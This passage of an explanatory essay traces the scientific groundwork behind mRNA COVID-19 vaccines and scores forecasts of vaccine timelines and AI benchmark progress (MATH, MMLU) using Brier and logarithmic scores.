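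The last problem concerned the spike's shape, which changes when the virus fuses with a cell. The most useful antibodies recognise the earlier, "prefusion" shape, but a spike made on its own tends to spring into the later one. In *Immunogenicity and structures of a rationally designed prefusion MERS-CoV spike antigen*, Pallesen and colleagues (2017) altered the spike of the coronavirus that causes MERS, a deadly disease first identified in 2012. They replaced two neighbouring amino acids with proline, a stiff amino acid that prevents the refolding. The altered spike produced broader and more potent antibodies than the natural version. *Antibodies and vaccines against Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus*, a review from June 2019, described the method in enough detail for any specialist to follow.

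The same two changes also stabilised the spikes of other coronaviruses, and in 2020 researchers applied them to the new virus's spike. *Proscan*, a later paper on protein design, reports that most approved COVID-19 vaccines use them. The Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine protected people without them, so the changes were helpful but not essential.

| Problem | Advance | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
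| Making mRNA | Efficient synthesis without living cells | 1980s |
| Wrong immune response | Modified letters | 2005 |
| Wrong immune response | Purification | 2011 |
| Delivery | Lipid nanoparticles for self-amplifying mRNA | 2012 |
| Delivery | Lipid nanoparticles for ordinary mRNA | 2015 |
| Shape of the spike | Two prolines | 2017 |

Half of these advances came in the eight years before the pandemic. If a similar coronavirus had spread worldwide in 2010, mRNA developers would have had modified letters but no proven way to deliver the mRNA and no stable spike.

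### What an outsider could have known at the end of 2019

All of this was in scientific journals, and the 2018 review collected most of it. Pardi and colleagues wrote that recent advances had "largely overcome" the old problems of instability and delivery. They described a Zika vaccine, made with modified letters and lipid particles, that protected mice and monkeys after a single dose. They also reported early results from 23 volunteers who had received an mRNA vaccine against H10N8, a strain of bird flu, from the American company Moderna. All of them produced antibodies at levels above those expected to protect.

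The amount invested in the field was also public knowledge. Moderna had raised almost $2 billion by the time of the review, and it raised about $600 million more when it went public in December 2018. In Germany, CureVac and BioNTech were developing mRNA vaccines with large drug companies. The Canadian magazine Maclean's pointed out during the pandemic that BioNTech had already been working on a flu vaccine with Pfizer before the two became partners on COVID-19.

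Some of the public money was explicitly meant to speed up vaccine development. The US government's biomedical development agency, BARDA, was supporting trials of Moderna's Zika vaccine. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), founded after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa and funded by governments and charities, hoped to raise $1 billion for vaccine methods that developers could quickly adapt to new outbreaks. In 2019 it awarded CureVac up to $34 million to develop a portable machine for making mRNA vaccines.

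*The promise of mRNA vaccines* (Jackson, Kester and colleagues, 2020) presented the industry's view on 4 February 2020, before anyone had tested a COVID-19 vaccine in people. It listed rapid response among the method's advantages. Readers could already tell from public information that mRNA vaccines were plausible, well funded and potentially fast. There were therefore early signs, and the claim that only insiders could see them is weak.

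### Signs that pointed the other way

The public evidence also gave good reasons for doubt. Nearly thirty years after the first experiment in mice, no regulator had licensed an mRNA vaccine for any disease. A review by Pardi and colleagues listed ten registered trials of mRNA vaccines against infections as of May 2017. Seven were for HIV, and none had reached phase 3, the large final trials that test whether a vaccine prevents disease. The completed HIV trials it discussed had produced immune responses but no clinical benefit.

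The most discouraging result came from CureVac's rabies vaccine, which had worked well in mice and pigs before researchers tested it in 101 healthy volunteers. Of those injected with an ordinary needle, 98% produced no detectable neutralising antibodies, the kind that stop a virus from entering cells. Needle-free devices did better, but the antibodies largely waned within a year in volunteers followed for that long. About 78% of volunteers had reactions such as fever, headache or chills. Even Moderna's more successful flu vaccine produced lower antibody levels in people than in animals. CureVac also announced in January 2017 that its prostate cancer vaccine had failed to prolong patients' lives.

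DNA vaccines were a troubling precedent. Like mRNA vaccines, they deliver genetic instructions instead of a protein and worked well in animals, and researchers had been enthusiastic about them since the early 1990s. But immune responses in people were repeatedly weaker, and by the end of 2019 no DNA vaccine had been licensed for human use. Promising animal results and hopeful researchers were therefore weak evidence that mRNA vaccines would succeed, since DNA vaccines had had both for 25 years. Optimism in a review is especially weak evidence when the people who wrote it work in the field, and Weissman co-wrote the 2018 review.

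Practical obstacles also remained. American and European regulators had issued no specific guidance for mRNA vaccines, developers stored most early products at −70°C, and nobody had manufactured mRNA vaccines for millions of people. Researchers also disagreed about the chemistry. Two teams had found that unmodified mRNA worked at least as well as modified mRNA, contrary to Karikó's results. The choice mattered for CureVac, which used unmodified mRNA in its first COVID-19 vaccine. That vaccine was only 48% effective in its main trial in 2021, though new variants of the virus and a low dose may also have contributed to the poor result.

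Early scepticism about mRNA does not show that everyone was blind to its promise, though some accounts treat it that way. ASBMB's *The perfect storm* reports that Karikó and Weissman founded a company in 2006 that struggled to find investors and ran out of money. Progress Educational Trust's *Nobel Prize for work that led to mRNA vaccines* reports that Weissman recalled colleagues at meetings telling him mRNA would never work. But scientists whose ideas fail have similar memories and are rarely asked about them. In 2006, before the advances in purification and delivery, an investor could reasonably have declined. Doubt was harder to justify in 2018 and 2019, but investors were still lukewarm, and Moderna's shares ended 2019 below their initial offering price.

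A close reader could have resolved some of the conflict. The disappointing rabies vaccine used unmodified mRNA and no lipid nanoparticles. Vaccines that combined modified mRNA with lipid nanoparticles had done better, but they had been in human trials only briefly. Averaging the results of all mRNA vaccines would have hidden this difference. Pardi and colleagues warned that the two disappointing clinical reports covered only two versions of the technology and that others might perform quite differently.

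### Why 2020 was fast

According to *mRNA Innovates the Vaccine Field* (Pardi, 2021), developers created and tested the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in 11 months. Existing scientific knowledge saved time at the start, because Moderna didn't need to discover which protein to use, how to stabilise it or how to package it. The company had a design within two days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public, and the first volunteer received the vaccine about nine weeks later, on 16 March 2020.

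Trials took much less time than usual because developers overlapped the phases. A phase 1 trial usually tests safety and doses in a few dozen people, phase 2 extends this to hundreds, and phase 3 measures protection in thousands. Companies normally finish one phase, study the results and raise money before starting the next. Moderna started phase 2 in May and phase 3 in July while it was still following its phase 1 volunteers. Pfizer and BioNTech combined phases 2 and 3 in a single trial. The final trials were still large. Moderna's had about 30,000 participants, and Pfizer and BioNTech's had more than 43,000.

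Manufacturing also started early. A company usually waits for good trial results before it makes a vaccine in bulk, since it would have to throw the doses away if the trial failed. In 2020 governments took on much of this risk. Through Operation Warp Speed, the United States committed about $2.5 billion to Moderna for development and the first 100 million doses. It promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the vaccine succeeded. Pfizer accepted no American money for development, but its partner BioNTech received up to €375 million from the German government. Early manufacturing did little to speed up the trial results, but it let vaccination begin within days of authorisation.

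The spread of the virus itself shortened the trials. A vaccine trial gives some volunteers the vaccine and others a placebo, and it ends when enough of them have fallen ill to compare the two groups. Suppose that a trial needs 160 cases among 20,000 people on the placebo. If 0.4% of them fall ill each month, this takes two months. If 0.04% do, it takes 20. Pfizer and BioNTech announced their first results on 9 November, after 94 cases. Infections were rising so fast that they had 170 by 18 November, of which 162 were in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. As the groups were about the same size, the vaccine's efficacy was:

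1 − 8 ÷ 162 ≈ 95%

The vaccine's high efficacy also made the result clear sooner. The FDA had asked for an efficacy of at least 50%, and researchers would have needed more cases to show that a vaccine just above that threshold worked.

Earlier vaccines give some idea of how unusual the speed was, although their clocks start at different points:

| Disease | Starting point | First approval or authorisation | Time taken |
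|---|---|---|---|
| Mumps | Isolation of the vaccine strain, 1963 | 1967 | About 4 years |
| Pandemic flu | Identification of the virus, April 2009 | September 2009 | About 5 months |
| Ebola | Report of the West African epidemic, March 2014 | November 2019 | More than 5 years |
| MERS | Identification of the virus, 2012 | None by early 2026 | More than 13 years |
| COVID-19 | Publication of the genetic sequence, January 2020 | December 2020 | 11 months |

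Writers often cite mumps as the previous record for a new vaccine. The 2009 flu vaccine came faster, but it was a new version of a product that manufacturers already made every year. Ebola researchers had a promising candidate almost a decade before the epidemic. The COVID-19 vaccines first received only emergency authorisation. The FDA fully approved the Pfizer vaccine in August 2021, after 19 months, less than half the time for mumps. Measured from the mouse experiment of 1990, however, mRNA vaccines took thirty years.

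MERS is the most useful comparison, because its virus is related to the one that causes COVID-19 and researchers developed the stabilised spike for it first. *A stabilized MERS-CoV spike ferritin nanoparticle vaccine*, a paper from February 2026, reported that there was still no approved vaccine. MERS had caused 2,627 confirmed cases since 2012, or about 200 a year, so few that an ordinary trial could not recruit enough people who would catch it and companies could not expect large sales.

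The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that the main obstacle to mRNA vaccines was a lack of resources, because Operation Warp Speed helped solve many design and manufacturing problems within months. This is partly right, since more money in 2015 would probably have produced better trials and factories sooner. But the programme relied on a spike design that researchers did not publish until 2017, and money alone could not have supplied the infections that the trials needed.

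The conditions of the pandemic probably explain more of the speed than mRNA does, because vaccines of other types were developed almost as fast. CanSino, a Chinese company, also began human trials in mid-March, using a modified cold virus. By the end of December 2020, Britain had authorised the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine, and China had approved one from Sinopharm that contained killed virus, a much older technology. Both arrived within a month of the Pfizer vaccine. These vaccines too benefited from the public money, the overlapping trials and the high infection rates. mRNA did make a fast start easier, and the mRNA vaccines were more effective.

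### Three predictions to judge separately

In December 2019, a forecaster might have thought an mRNA vaccine very unlikely to reach the public within a year. That forecast would have failed, but not necessarily because the forecaster misunderstood mRNA. It depended on whether the method would work, how fast developers could use it in a pandemic, and whether a pandemic was about to happen.

The public evidence supported some optimism that the method would work. Several companies had money and products in human trials, the delivery system had passed a regulator's review, and the best recent formulations had produced antibodies in people. But no mRNA vaccine had yet been proven to prevent any disease in humans, so a forecaster could reasonably have put the chance that regulators would eventually license one at somewhat above one half. A forecaster who put it near zero would have ignored too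 much of this evidence. A confident prediction of 95% efficacy would also have been unjustified, because nobody could tell from antibody levels in a few dozen people how well a vaccine would protect against a virus not yet discovered.

The forecast about speed is conditional, giving the probability of a fast vaccine if a pandemic happens. There were good signs that development would start quickly, since companies could design a vaccine in days and CEPI was paying them to prepare. The signs that it would also finish quickly were weaker, because outsiders could have worked out that a pandemic would bring money and infections, but not whether the first candidates would succeed or how common the disease would be where the trials took place. According to *Discoveries concerning nucleoside base modifications* (2023), the Nobel Prize's scientific background to the award, few people thought vaccines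 could come in time to help, even after the virus had appeared. A 20% chance of a vaccine within a year, given a pandemic, would have been a cautious but reasonable forecast.

The timing of the pandemic was nearly unpredictable. There had been four flu pandemics since 1918, about one every 25 years, which suggests a chance of about 4% in any given year. In 2019, experts warned of a pandemic, but they had also done so in many earlier years, so their warnings gave little reason to single out 2020.

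An unconditional forecast of an mRNA vaccine in 2020 has to take account of this. No mRNA vaccine was close enough to approval to arrive that year without an emergency, so the calculation is:

4% chance of a pandemic × 20% chance of a vaccine if there is one = 0.8%

Tripling the conditional forecast to 60% would raise the overall probability to only 2.4%, so even someone who understood mRNA vaccines extremely well would still have called a vaccine in 2020 very unlikely.

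The logarithmic score can be split between the two events. A forecast of 0.8% scores ln 0.008, or −4.83, which is the sum of ln 0.04 (−3.22) for the pandemic and ln 0.2 (−1.61) for the vaccine. Two-thirds of the penalty therefore comes from failing to predict the pandemic. A forecaster who responded to the whole miss by becoming much more optimistic about new medical technologies would be correcting the wrong belief. Forecasts made later in 2020 are a fairer test of what people believed about vaccines, because the pandemic had already begun.

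### How mRNA products have fared since

Other mRNA vaccines did not quickly follow those for COVID-19, which suggests that mRNA had not made vaccine development fast in general. The US approved Moderna's vaccine against RSV, a common lung infection, in May 2024, a year after two protein vaccines had reached the market. Both protein vaccines used a stabilised version of the virus's fusion protein. In October 2025 Moderna announced that its vaccine against cytomegalovirus, which can harm unborn babies, had failed in phase 3.

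Flu took longer than RSV. On 5 August 2026 the FDA approved the first mRNA flu vaccine, Moderna's mFlusiva, after a trial in more than 40,000 people over 50 (Park, 2026, *FDA Approves the First mRNA Flu Vaccine*). People who received it had 26.6% fewer cases of flu than those who received a standard vaccine (Shroff, 2026, *mFlusiva becomes the first mRNA influenza vaccine approved by the FDA*). This improvement is useful but much less dramatic than the COVID-19 result, partly because mFlusiva was compared with a working vaccine instead of a placebo. The approval for people aged 65 and over depends on further data.

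Moderna first tested this vaccine in people in July 2021, so it took about five years, even though the company already had a licensed mRNA product, working factories and plenty of money. Early versions produced weak responses to some flu strains, and one large trial had too few flu cases at its first planned check to give an early answer. Politics also caused delays. The FDA refused to consider the application in February 2026 and later reversed its decision, as *A short history of messenger RNA vaccines’ long road* recounts. The method has now worked against three respiratory viruses, but only the pandemic vaccines took less than a year.

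## Scoring the forecasts for a COVID-19 vaccine

Even forecasts made after the pandemic had begun need careful scoring, because the question "when will there be a vaccine?" had several correct answers in the United States, with dates spread over more than eight months.

The FDA issued its first emergency authorisation for a COVID-19 vaccine on 11 December 2020, and doses began shipping to health workers and other priority groups two days later, according to BioPharm International's *First COVID-19 Vaccine Heads to US Patients* (2020). Vaccination was not open to all adults in every state until 19 April 2021 (ABC News' *All US adults now eligible for COVID-19 vaccines* (2021)). The FDA stressed in December that emergency authorisation is not approval, and it did not fully approve the Pfizer vaccine until 23 August 2021.

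The date when there were "enough doses for most people" depends on whether one counts doses made or doses injected, and one dose per person or two. The Hill's *All adults in US now eligible for COVID-19 vaccine* reports that by 19 April about half of American adults, 131 million people, had received at least one dose, and vaccinators were giving 3.2 million doses a day.

### What 28 vaccine experts expected

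Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2020), in *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*, surveyed 28 specialists in late June 2020. Half of them had worked with vaccines for 25 years or more. Most were academics, and 20 of the 28 were based in Canada. Each gave a soonest, a best and a latest date for three milestones in the United States or Canada. McGill Reporter's *Expert opinion* published the group's averages:

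| Milestone | Soonest | Best guess | Latest | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First results from a trial of at least 5,000 people | December 2020 | March 2021 | July 2021 | 9 November 2020 |
| Vaccine available to those at highest risk | February 2021 | March or April 2021 | December 2021 | Mid-December 2020 |
| Vaccine available to the general public | June 2021 | September or October 2021 | July 2022 | 19 April 2021 |

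The experts' best guesses were about four months too late for the trial, three to four months too late for people at highest risk, and five to six months too late for the general public. All three events came before the experts' average "soonest" date. US officials who were then talking about early 2021 were closer.

The experts' performance is harder to judge because "soonest", like Fauci's 12 to 18 months, has no probability attached. "Soonest" may have meant a date with a 5% chance of being beaten, or only a fast but realistic schedule. The three results are also not independent, because early trial results brought forward everything that followed.

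The experts also estimated the chances of two setbacks. Their median probability was 30% that the first widely used vaccine would receive a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind, and 40% that the first large trial would fail to show efficacy. Neither setback occurred. The vaccine's label has carried information about heart inflammation since 2021, according to the FDA (2025), but not in a boxed warning. Some officials later recommended one, but the agency's head said it had no plans to add one (Bloomberg, *FDA Chief Says No Plans to Put Boxed Warning on Covid Vaccines*, 2025), and The Medical Letter's *2026-2027 COVID-19 Vaccination* (2026) mentions none.

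The Brier scores are 0.3² = 0.09 for the warning and 0.4² = 0.16 for the trial. Both are better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by saying 50%, and neither forecast was a miss.

The wording of a question could make a safety forecast look much more alarming. In Metaculus' *Forecasting COVID-19* (2020), experts gave a median probability of 98% that at least ten serious adverse events would be attributed to the first vaccine within a year. They also expected any approved vaccine to be safe for most people. The two forecasts are consistent, because ten serious reactions would be very few among millions of recipients.

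### Pooling experts and trained forecasters

For *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing* (2022), McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu collected full probability distributions, which are easier to score. They ran four monthly surveys on Metaculus between June and September 2020. Ten experts in vaccines, infectious disease or related fields and eleven trained forecasters each took part in at least one survey. The forecasters ranked in the top 1% of about 15,000 Metaculus users and did not need a medical background.

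For the first few days of each survey, participants could not see one another's forecasts. The researchers then showed them the pooled forecast and let them revise their own. The pooled forecast was a simple average of the participants' probability curves. If one person gave a 10% chance of approval by December and another gave 30%, their pooled chance would be 20%. This method preserves disagreement, so the pooled distribution is often wide. In June, the 80% interval for the approval date (10th to 90th percentile) spanned 637 days.

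| Survey | Milestone | Pooled median | 80% interval | What happened | Months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Any approval, US or EU | May 2021 | November 2020 to August 2022 | December 2020 | 5 |
| July | Any approval, US or EU | April 2021 | October 2020 to July 2022 | December 2020 | 4 |
| August | Emergency authorisation, US or EU | February 2021 | September 2020 to September 2022 | December 2020 | 2 |
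| August | Normal approval, US or EU | July 2021 | December 2020 to October 2022 | 21 December 2020 | 7 |
| September | Emergency authorisation, US | January 2021 | October 2020 to November 2021 | 11 December 2020 | 1 |
| September | Normal approval, US | October 2021 | January 2021 to March 2023 | 23 August 2021 | 2 |

The September forecasts were good. They put normal approval in the United States 285 days after emergency authorisation, and the actual gap was 255 days. The earlier medians were too late, but five of the six outcomes fell inside the 80% interval and the sixth fell at its edge, so none was a miss at the one-in-twenty threshold.

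The wording of the questions explains part of the table. The EU granted the Pfizer vaccine a conditional marketing authorisation on 21 December 2020, which McAndrew and colleagues counted as normal approval. A question about normal approval "in the US or EU" therefore resolved eight months earlier than one about the US alone.

Between the August and September surveys, the median forecast date for normal approval moved three months later. The preprint of *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing* suggests that political pressure may have influenced forecasters, but the shift is poor evidence of that. The preprint describes both questions as being about US approval, whereas the list of questions in the published version shows that the August question also covered the EU. Dropping one of the two regulators would by itself tend to push the expected date back.

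The pool did much worse on efficacy. In June it gave only a 12% chance that a vaccine would demonstrate 70% efficacy by 10 December 2020, and its median date was 13 August 2021, eight months too late. In August its median efficacy for a vaccine with emergency authorisation was 50%, compared with the actual 95%. It gave a 51% probability to an efficacy of 50% or less, although the FDA had already named 50% as its threshold. The forecasters expected a vaccine with normal approval to do better, with a median of 67%, but the vaccine authorised for emergency use later received normal approval too. Their forecast for the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine was more accurate, with a median of 55% compared with the 61% that McAndrew and colleagues used to score it.

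The pool's forecast for treatments was also too late. In June, its median date for the first treatment to show a survival benefit in a large randomised trial was March 2021. Researchers published such a result for dexamethasone, an anti-inflammatory drug, about eight months earlier, on 17 July 2020. That date fell at the 6th percentile of the forecast, so the forecast narrowly avoided counting as a miss.

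Across 15 questions, trained forecasters had slightly better average logarithmic scores than the experts, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The forecast combining everyone's predictions was never the best or the worst on any question. Its main benefit was protection against a bad individual forecast.

### A model with a 50% date

In October 2020 the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, published a model of the whole field of vaccine candidates. For *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions*, McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues (2020) interviewed 16 experts about how long each phase of development would take and how likely candidates were to pass it. They then ran 30,000 simulations, each time drawing a duration for every phase and determining at random whether each candidate succeeded.

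At least one vaccine won approval by the end of April 2021 in half of McDonnell and colleagues' simulations, and by the end of that year in 85%. They defined approval as full or conditional approval by what the World Health Organization calls a stringent regulator, a group that includes the American and European agencies. They excluded emergency authorisation, so the American decision of 11 December 2020 does not count, but the European decision ten days later does. By that definition, the median forecast was four months too late, and it was a bad miss because the forecast probability of approval in 2020 was only 1.7%.

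The August pool had forecast almost the same event, normal approval in the US or EU. Its median was July 2021, three months further from the truth than the model's. But the pool put its 10th percentile in December 2020, so it gave roughly a 10% chance to approval by the end of the year. On the question of whether approval would come in 2020, the logarithmic scores are:

- August pool: ln 0.10 ≈ −2.3
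- October model: ln 0.017 ≈ −4.1

The model's central date was closer, but its score was much worse because it almost ruled out what happened.

The forecast was probably too late partly because the model left little room for several phases to go unusually well. For each phase, McDonnell and colleagues used the 20th percentile of the experts' answers as the best case, which was three months for the final trial and one month for regulatory review. In reality, Moderna reported results less than four months after starting its final trial, and the European regulator took about three weeks from Pfizer and BioNTech's formal application. When the researchers raised the chances of success by one standard deviation and divided the durations by 1.5, the 50% date moved to January 2021, about a month late.

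The experts expected the first vaccines to be about 61% effective, much the same mistake as the pooled forecasters made. They also gave a well-funded candidate only a 46% chance of passing its final trial, compared with 60–70% for past vaccines. Many thought developers would rush weak candidates through the early phases and the candidates' flaws would appear in the last one.

The forecast for manufacturing was further off than the forecast for approval. McDonnell and colleagues calculated that vaccinating the world's health workers would take 115 million doses, allowing for two doses each and 15% wastage. They expected production to reach that total no earlier than December 2021. The United States alone had given more doses than that by 19 April, so the estimate was at least eight months too late. The pooled forecasters did better. They expected manufacturers to need a median of 18 weeks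 after approval to make 100 million doses of a DNA or RNA vaccine.

### One date, several verdicts

A reader who remembered only that the think tank had predicted "a vaccine by the end of April 2021" could reach almost any verdict on it:

| Milestone used to score the date | Actual date | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency authorisation in the US | 11 December 2020 | More than 4 months too slow |
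| Full or conditional approval by a stringent regulator | 21 December 2020 | 4 months too slow |
| Every American adult eligible | 19 April 2021 | 11 days too slow |
| Full approval in the US | 23 August 2021 | Nearly 4 months too fast |

Only the second row scores what McDonnell and colleagues predicted.

The superforecasters' prediction is harder to score because it depends on what "widely available" means. Bloomberg Businessweek's *‘Superforecasters’ Say a Covid-19 Vaccine Is Still a Ways Off* (May 2020) reported that forecasters at Good Judgment Inc., a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, gave a 9% chance that a vaccine would be "widely available" before April 2021. If that means every American adult could get one, it hadn't happened by the deadline, and the forecast earns an excellent logarithmic score of ln 0.91, or −0.09. But The Hill's figures imply that roughly 70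 million Americans or more had received a dose by then. If that counts as widely available, the score is ln 0.09, or −2.41.

Fauci's estimate of 12 to 18 months, which other experts shared, is similarly ambiguous. *A review of COVID-19 vaccines in development* (Sanicas et al., 2020) describes it as the time needed to bring a fast-tracked vaccine "to market". Emergency authorisation came just before this range, but general availability came 15 months after January 2020, in the middle of it.

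Some experts were not too pessimistic about any of these milestones. *Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19*, a May 2020 survey of more than 1,000 virus researchers, found that most thought a vaccine likely within 18 months (by November 2021). Even full American approval came before then. The paper called their view "very optimistic", because a new vaccine usually takes ten years. But it is easier to say that something is likely by a distant deadline than to give an accurate median, so the survey doesn't show that virus researchers were better forecasters than Kane's vaccine specialists.

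### Why past vaccines were a poor guide

The ten-year figure came from a reference class, a set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate a new one. Pronker, Weenen and colleagues (2013), in *Risk in Vaccine Research and Development Quantified*, studied vaccine projects from 1998 to 2009 and found that the average vaccine took 10.71 years from preclinical work to market. McAndrew and colleagues suggest that forecasters relied on such histories because they had little other data, which would explain why their early forecasts predicted a vaccine later than it arrived.

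Most of those projects lacked the money and the infections that sped up development in 2020. *Development of a TB vaccine trial site in Africa*, a paper published that June, warned that the historical figures came from projects with "limited government and industry involvement and a minimal global effort". A forecaster could have known then that the average reflected conditions that no longer applied.

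Average development times also hide fast cases. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Probability of Success and Timelines for the Development of Vaccines* summarises a study of vaccines for emerging viral diseases. The average time from phase 2 to approval was 4.4 years, but the shortest was 6.4 weeks. Only 10% of the vaccines were licensed within ten years of phase 2, and most of those were for pandemic or bird flu. The summary said that licensing a COVID-19 vaccine within 18 months would be unprecedented for any virus except influenza. This was accurate about the past, but few earlier programmes had faced a comparable emergency.

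Success rates depended heavily on which projects one counted. Pronker's data gave the average vaccine a 6% chance of reaching the market, while *Estimating Probabilities of Success of Vaccine and Other Anti-Infective Therapeutic Development Programs* gives 39.6% for programmes with industry sponsors. Both figures concern a single project, whereas the world needed only one success among many. In McDonnell's model, the ten candidates with the most outside funding had an average success rate of 18.7% by September 2023. If their fates were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed was:

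1 − (1 − 0.187)¹⁰ ≈ 87%

Candidates that share a technology can fail for the same reason, so the true figure for those ten would be lower, but still far above the chance for any one of them.

Participants in McAndrew's surveys left an average of only 2.2 comments per question, so we have little direct evidence of how the better forecasters reasoned. One wrote in June that "pressure on the FDA to approve something will be enormous" once early phase 3 results arrived. This forecaster was considering how regulators would behave in the emergency, which past averages could not show. By September the participants also knew that the final trials had begun, and the survey asked separately about emergency authorisation and normal approval.

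With that information, a forecaster could add up the remaining steps. Moderna began its final trial on 27 July, and Pfizer's large trial was running at about the same time. If half the volunteers received a first dose within six weeks, they would be due Pfizer's second dose three weeks later. The FDA's October guidance asked for a median of two months of follow-up after the second dose. Allowing three more weeks for review gives about 19 December, eight days after the actual authorisation. This schedule assumes that the vaccine works and that enough volunteers catch the virus, so it is too optimistic to serve as a median forecast. But it shows that authorisation in December was a realistic possibility, which a forecast based on a ten-year average would have missed.

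## Scoring the language model forecasts of 2022 and 2023

The language model forecasts need less interpretation than the vaccine forecasts, because the organisers chose the measure, the deadline and the rules before anyone made a prediction. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group created the MATH benchmark, commissioned the 2021 contest from Hypermind. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

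MATH and MMLU test language models, while the other two benchmarks test computer vision. In Something Something v2, a system must recognise what is happening in short videos. In CIFAR-10, it must sort small photographs into ten categories. The contest used a harder version of CIFAR-10 that measures robust accuracy, which is accuracy on photographs that an adversary has slightly altered to trick the system into a wrong answer.

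| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, far into the upper tails. The vision results fell inside, though not near the middle. If the forecasts had been sound and the questions unrelated, two or more of the four results would have landed outside the intervals about 5% of the time:

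1 − 0.9⁴ − (4 × 0.1 × 0.9³) ≈ 0.05

That is only moderate evidence against the forecasters, especially since one mistaken belief about language models could have caused both errors. The size of the MATH error is stronger evidence, because the result was four times the central estimate.

Forecasters were nearly right about video and slightly too optimistic about robustness, so they did not underestimate AI in general. Steinhardt found the robustness result worrying because it suggested that AI was becoming capable faster than it was becoming safe, but a shortfall of 3.8 points on one benchmark is weak evidence for that.

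The forecasters may not have tried very hard, but better pay and better tools were evidently not enough to prevent an underestimate. The organisers had set aside $3,000 for the 2022 versions of all six questions (two concerned computing power), and 60 to 70 people took part, so an average forecaster could expect about $8 for the MATH question. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and an interest in AI, to predict the MATH score in 2026. The group used software that allowed distributions of any width. Its forecast for 2026 put the 75th percentile at about 50.3%, the score actually reached in 2022.

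Hardly any AI researchers registered a forecast, so nobody can say with confidence how they would have done. In August 2021, Steinhardt wrote that he was surprised that the contest's forecasters predicted more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and he suspected that most of his colleagues expected even slower progress than he did. *Language models surprised us*, an essay on the same forecasts, found no similar advance predictions from other researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) nevertheless reports that the experiment found that both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress. For the first year, the evidence about experts is mostly Steinhardt's own remarks and his impressions of other people's views.

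### If the deadline had come a day earlier

Google released Minerva, the model behind the MATH result, on the day of the deadline. The record the day before was 6.9%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast would have been 5.8 points too high instead of 37.6 points too low. That might even have counted as a miss in the opposite direction, if the forecasters had given less than a 5% chance to a year without improvement.

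The MMLU verdict would have stayed the same, because DeepMind's Chinchilla model had set that record three months before the deadline. As for MATH, the forecasts for later years would soon have exposed the same error:

| Date | Central forecast made in 2021 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | At least 94.8% |

The last score comes from a separate Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), which asked for the best score by the start of 2025. The answer was 94.8%. The two questions may have had slightly different rules, but that could hardly explain a gap of more than 40 points.

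Minerva had almost reached the level that forecasters expected three years later. Moving the deadline by one day would only have delayed the forecasts' poor score by a year. A question about when MATH scores would pass 50% would have been more robust, because releasing the model a day later would have changed the answer by only one day.

### The second year

For June 2023 Steinhardt made his own forecasts and published them with his reasoning on 17 July 2022. By the deadline, OpenAI researchers had reached 69.6% on MATH with a version of GPT-4 that they had trained further on mathematics, and GPT-4 itself had scored 86.4% on MMLU. The table compares the central forecasts with two mechanical rules:

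| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No change since June 2022 | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus | 74% | About 82% |
| Earlier trend continued for a year | 85.1% | 82% |
| **Result** | **69.6%** | **86.4%** |

Steinhardt did well, with the MATH result falling at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. Metaculus did about equally well. He judged its forecasts slightly better than his own because they were a little higher on MMLU, where his forecast had been less accurate than on MATH. The two sets of forecasts were similar partly because he had raised his MATH forecast towards the Metaculus figure.

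Both had also seen the first year's surprise. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) opened on 4 July 2022, four days after Minerva appeared. Hypermind's forecasters also knew about Minerva and could revise their forecasts until 14 August. Their MATH forecast was only 5.5 points too low, and Steinhardt thought that their narrower distribution deserved a better score than his. The MMLU result was far outside their range for the second year running.

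Outsiders could have caught the mistake in the MMLU forecast at the time. Chinchilla held the overall record of 67.5%, but Minerva was much better at the science and mathematics exams, which made up 19 of the 57 subjects. Using the better model for each group of subjects would have given 74.2%, above Hypermind's central forecast for a year later. Steinhardt (2022) pointed this out in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, a month before Hypermind's question closed.

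A participant in Hypermind's contest later said they had recused themselves from the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Unlike with MATH in 2021, somebody seems to have known the answer while outsiders were still forecasting. But outsiders on Metaculus came close without it, so a lack of inside information alone doesn't explain Hypermind's error.

The trend rule overshot by 15.5 points on MATH but matched Steinhardt on MMLU. He had estimated the MMLU trend at 1.2 points a month, which was a judgement because the intervals he looked at gave rates between 0.8 and 2.5 points. Continuing his rate for the full 15 months since Chinchilla's record, instead of 12, gives 85.5%, which is closer to the actual score than any of the human forecasts.

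### One forecast scored in full

Steinhardt's MATH forecast took his research group an hour and shows how a forecaster can build and score a distribution. He began with the chance that nothing would happen. Six language models had set broad records since the start of 2019, about 1.7 a year. If such releases come at random at a steady rate, the chance of a year without one is e^(−1.7), or 18%. He guessed that major papers on AI and mathematics appeared 1.1 times a year, which gives a 33% chance of none. If the two were unrelated, the chance of having neither would be:

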